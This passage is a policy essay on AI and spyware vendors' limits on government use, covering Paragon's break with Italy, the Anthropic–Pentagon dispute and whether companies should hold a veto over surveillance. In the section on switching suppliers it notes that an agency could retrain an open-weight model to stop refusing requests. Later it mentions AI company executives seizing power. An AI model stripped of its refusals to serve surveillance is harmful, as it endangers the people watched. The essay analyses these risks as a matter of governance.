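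### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, an Israeli company, makes Graphite, spyware that can read messages on a phone. In January 2025, the messaging service WhatsApp warned about 90 users that someone had targeted them with Graphite. Those warned included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within about a week, the press reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy because the company's terms forbid targeting journalists and civil society.

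An Italian parliamentary committee reported in June that two intelligence services had used Graphite, and that surveillance of some of the activists was lawful. It found no evidence that either service had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered to help check whether anyone had used its system against him, and had ended the contracts after the government declined. The government replied that the check would have exposed secret information to a private company, and that both sides had agreed to end the contracts. Citizen Lab later found traces of Graphite on the phone of another journalist at the same site, but the public still doesn't know who put it there.

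The Italian services lost access to Graphite, but it isn't publicly known whether they replaced it. They could probably have done so easily, because Italy has several spyware companies of its own. Paragon's terms did not prevent the targeting, and the company acted only after WhatsApp exposed it. Still, by breaking with the government publicly, Paragon put pressure on it to explain itself.

### How easily a government can switch suppliers

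A president looking for an AI model needs only one willing supplier, whereas in the earlier example of separate databases, a president needed the cooperation of all five agencies. If each of five companies has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will agree.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a company's refusal even less of an obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* counted five major Chinese models released in a single month, most of them easy to adapt. They offered many of the abilities of Claude or OpenAI's GPT at a fraction of the price. An American agency that distrusts Chinese models could use open-weight models from American or European companies. It could run one on its own computers and retrain it to stop refusing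 requests. A surveillance program doesn't need the most advanced model, since even cheap ones can read and summarize messages.

The Defense Department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that replacing a widely used model takes a lot of work. But Anthropic couldn't disable the copies already in use, and Amodei promised to support the department during the transition. Such an agency can continue its surveillance with the old model while it installs the new one. Unit 8200 had less time because it depended on Microsoft's servers, but it started moving its data well before Microsoft acted.

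### Should a company have a veto?

As Forethought argues, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. To punish Anthropic for refusing its demands, the administration had to make them public, defend them in two courts and disclose its emails. 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. A president secretly preparing a self-coup would want to avoid this attention.

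That benefit depends on the company knowing what the government wants. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government doesn't have to ask the company, and the president's lawyers decide what is lawful. Vendors also react too slowly to stop a self-coup in progress. Microsoft took seven weeks to react, and President Yoon's attempt in South Korea was over in about six hours. A vendor has a better chance of disrupting the months of preparation, such as compiling files on officers.

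The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, wants people accountable to the public to decide how the country fights. This is a strong argument about military operations abroad, where a supplier knows little and a delay could get people killed. It is weaker when domestic surveillance might help a president avoid the next election, as is the case for military officers deferring to civilians.

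Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but objects to a company setting them. Nobody elected Anthropic's leaders, and a new chief executive or board could quietly drop the limits. Gantt also notes that Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which could make costly principles harder to defend. That same month the government forced the company to disable its newest models, which shows that it has plenty of leverage over a supplier, whatever their contract allows.

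Gantt also argues, less convincingly, that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. The Senate had already failed to vote on the 2024 bill to restrict purchases of Americans' data before the public dispute over Anthropic's terms. Gantt concedes that the dispute attracted a great deal of attention. The argument is stronger for limits that a government accepts quietly, because voters may never hear about them.

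A vendor strong enough to enforce its limits could also become dangerous. If Anthropic could read every prompt on classified systems, it would learn whom the intelligence agencies were watching. If it could shut the models off, it could take sides in a constitutional crisis. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought count AI company executives among the people who might seize power. Anthropic's inability to see or control the military's models makes its limits harder to enforce but also protects the public from Anthropic. Giving a court or an inspector who answers to Congress access to the risk scores that Claude already records could improve enforcement without giving Anthropic this power.

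Gantt and the America First Policy Institute both want public officials to set the limits. The institute would leave decisions about war to officials who answer to the president. Applying that approach to domestic surveillance would put the president, the person most likely to usurp power, in charge of the limits. Gantt mainly wants Congress to legislate. A law barring agencies from using AI to analyze purchased data on Americans in bulk would apply to any model they used, including an open-weight one. But the president could veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.
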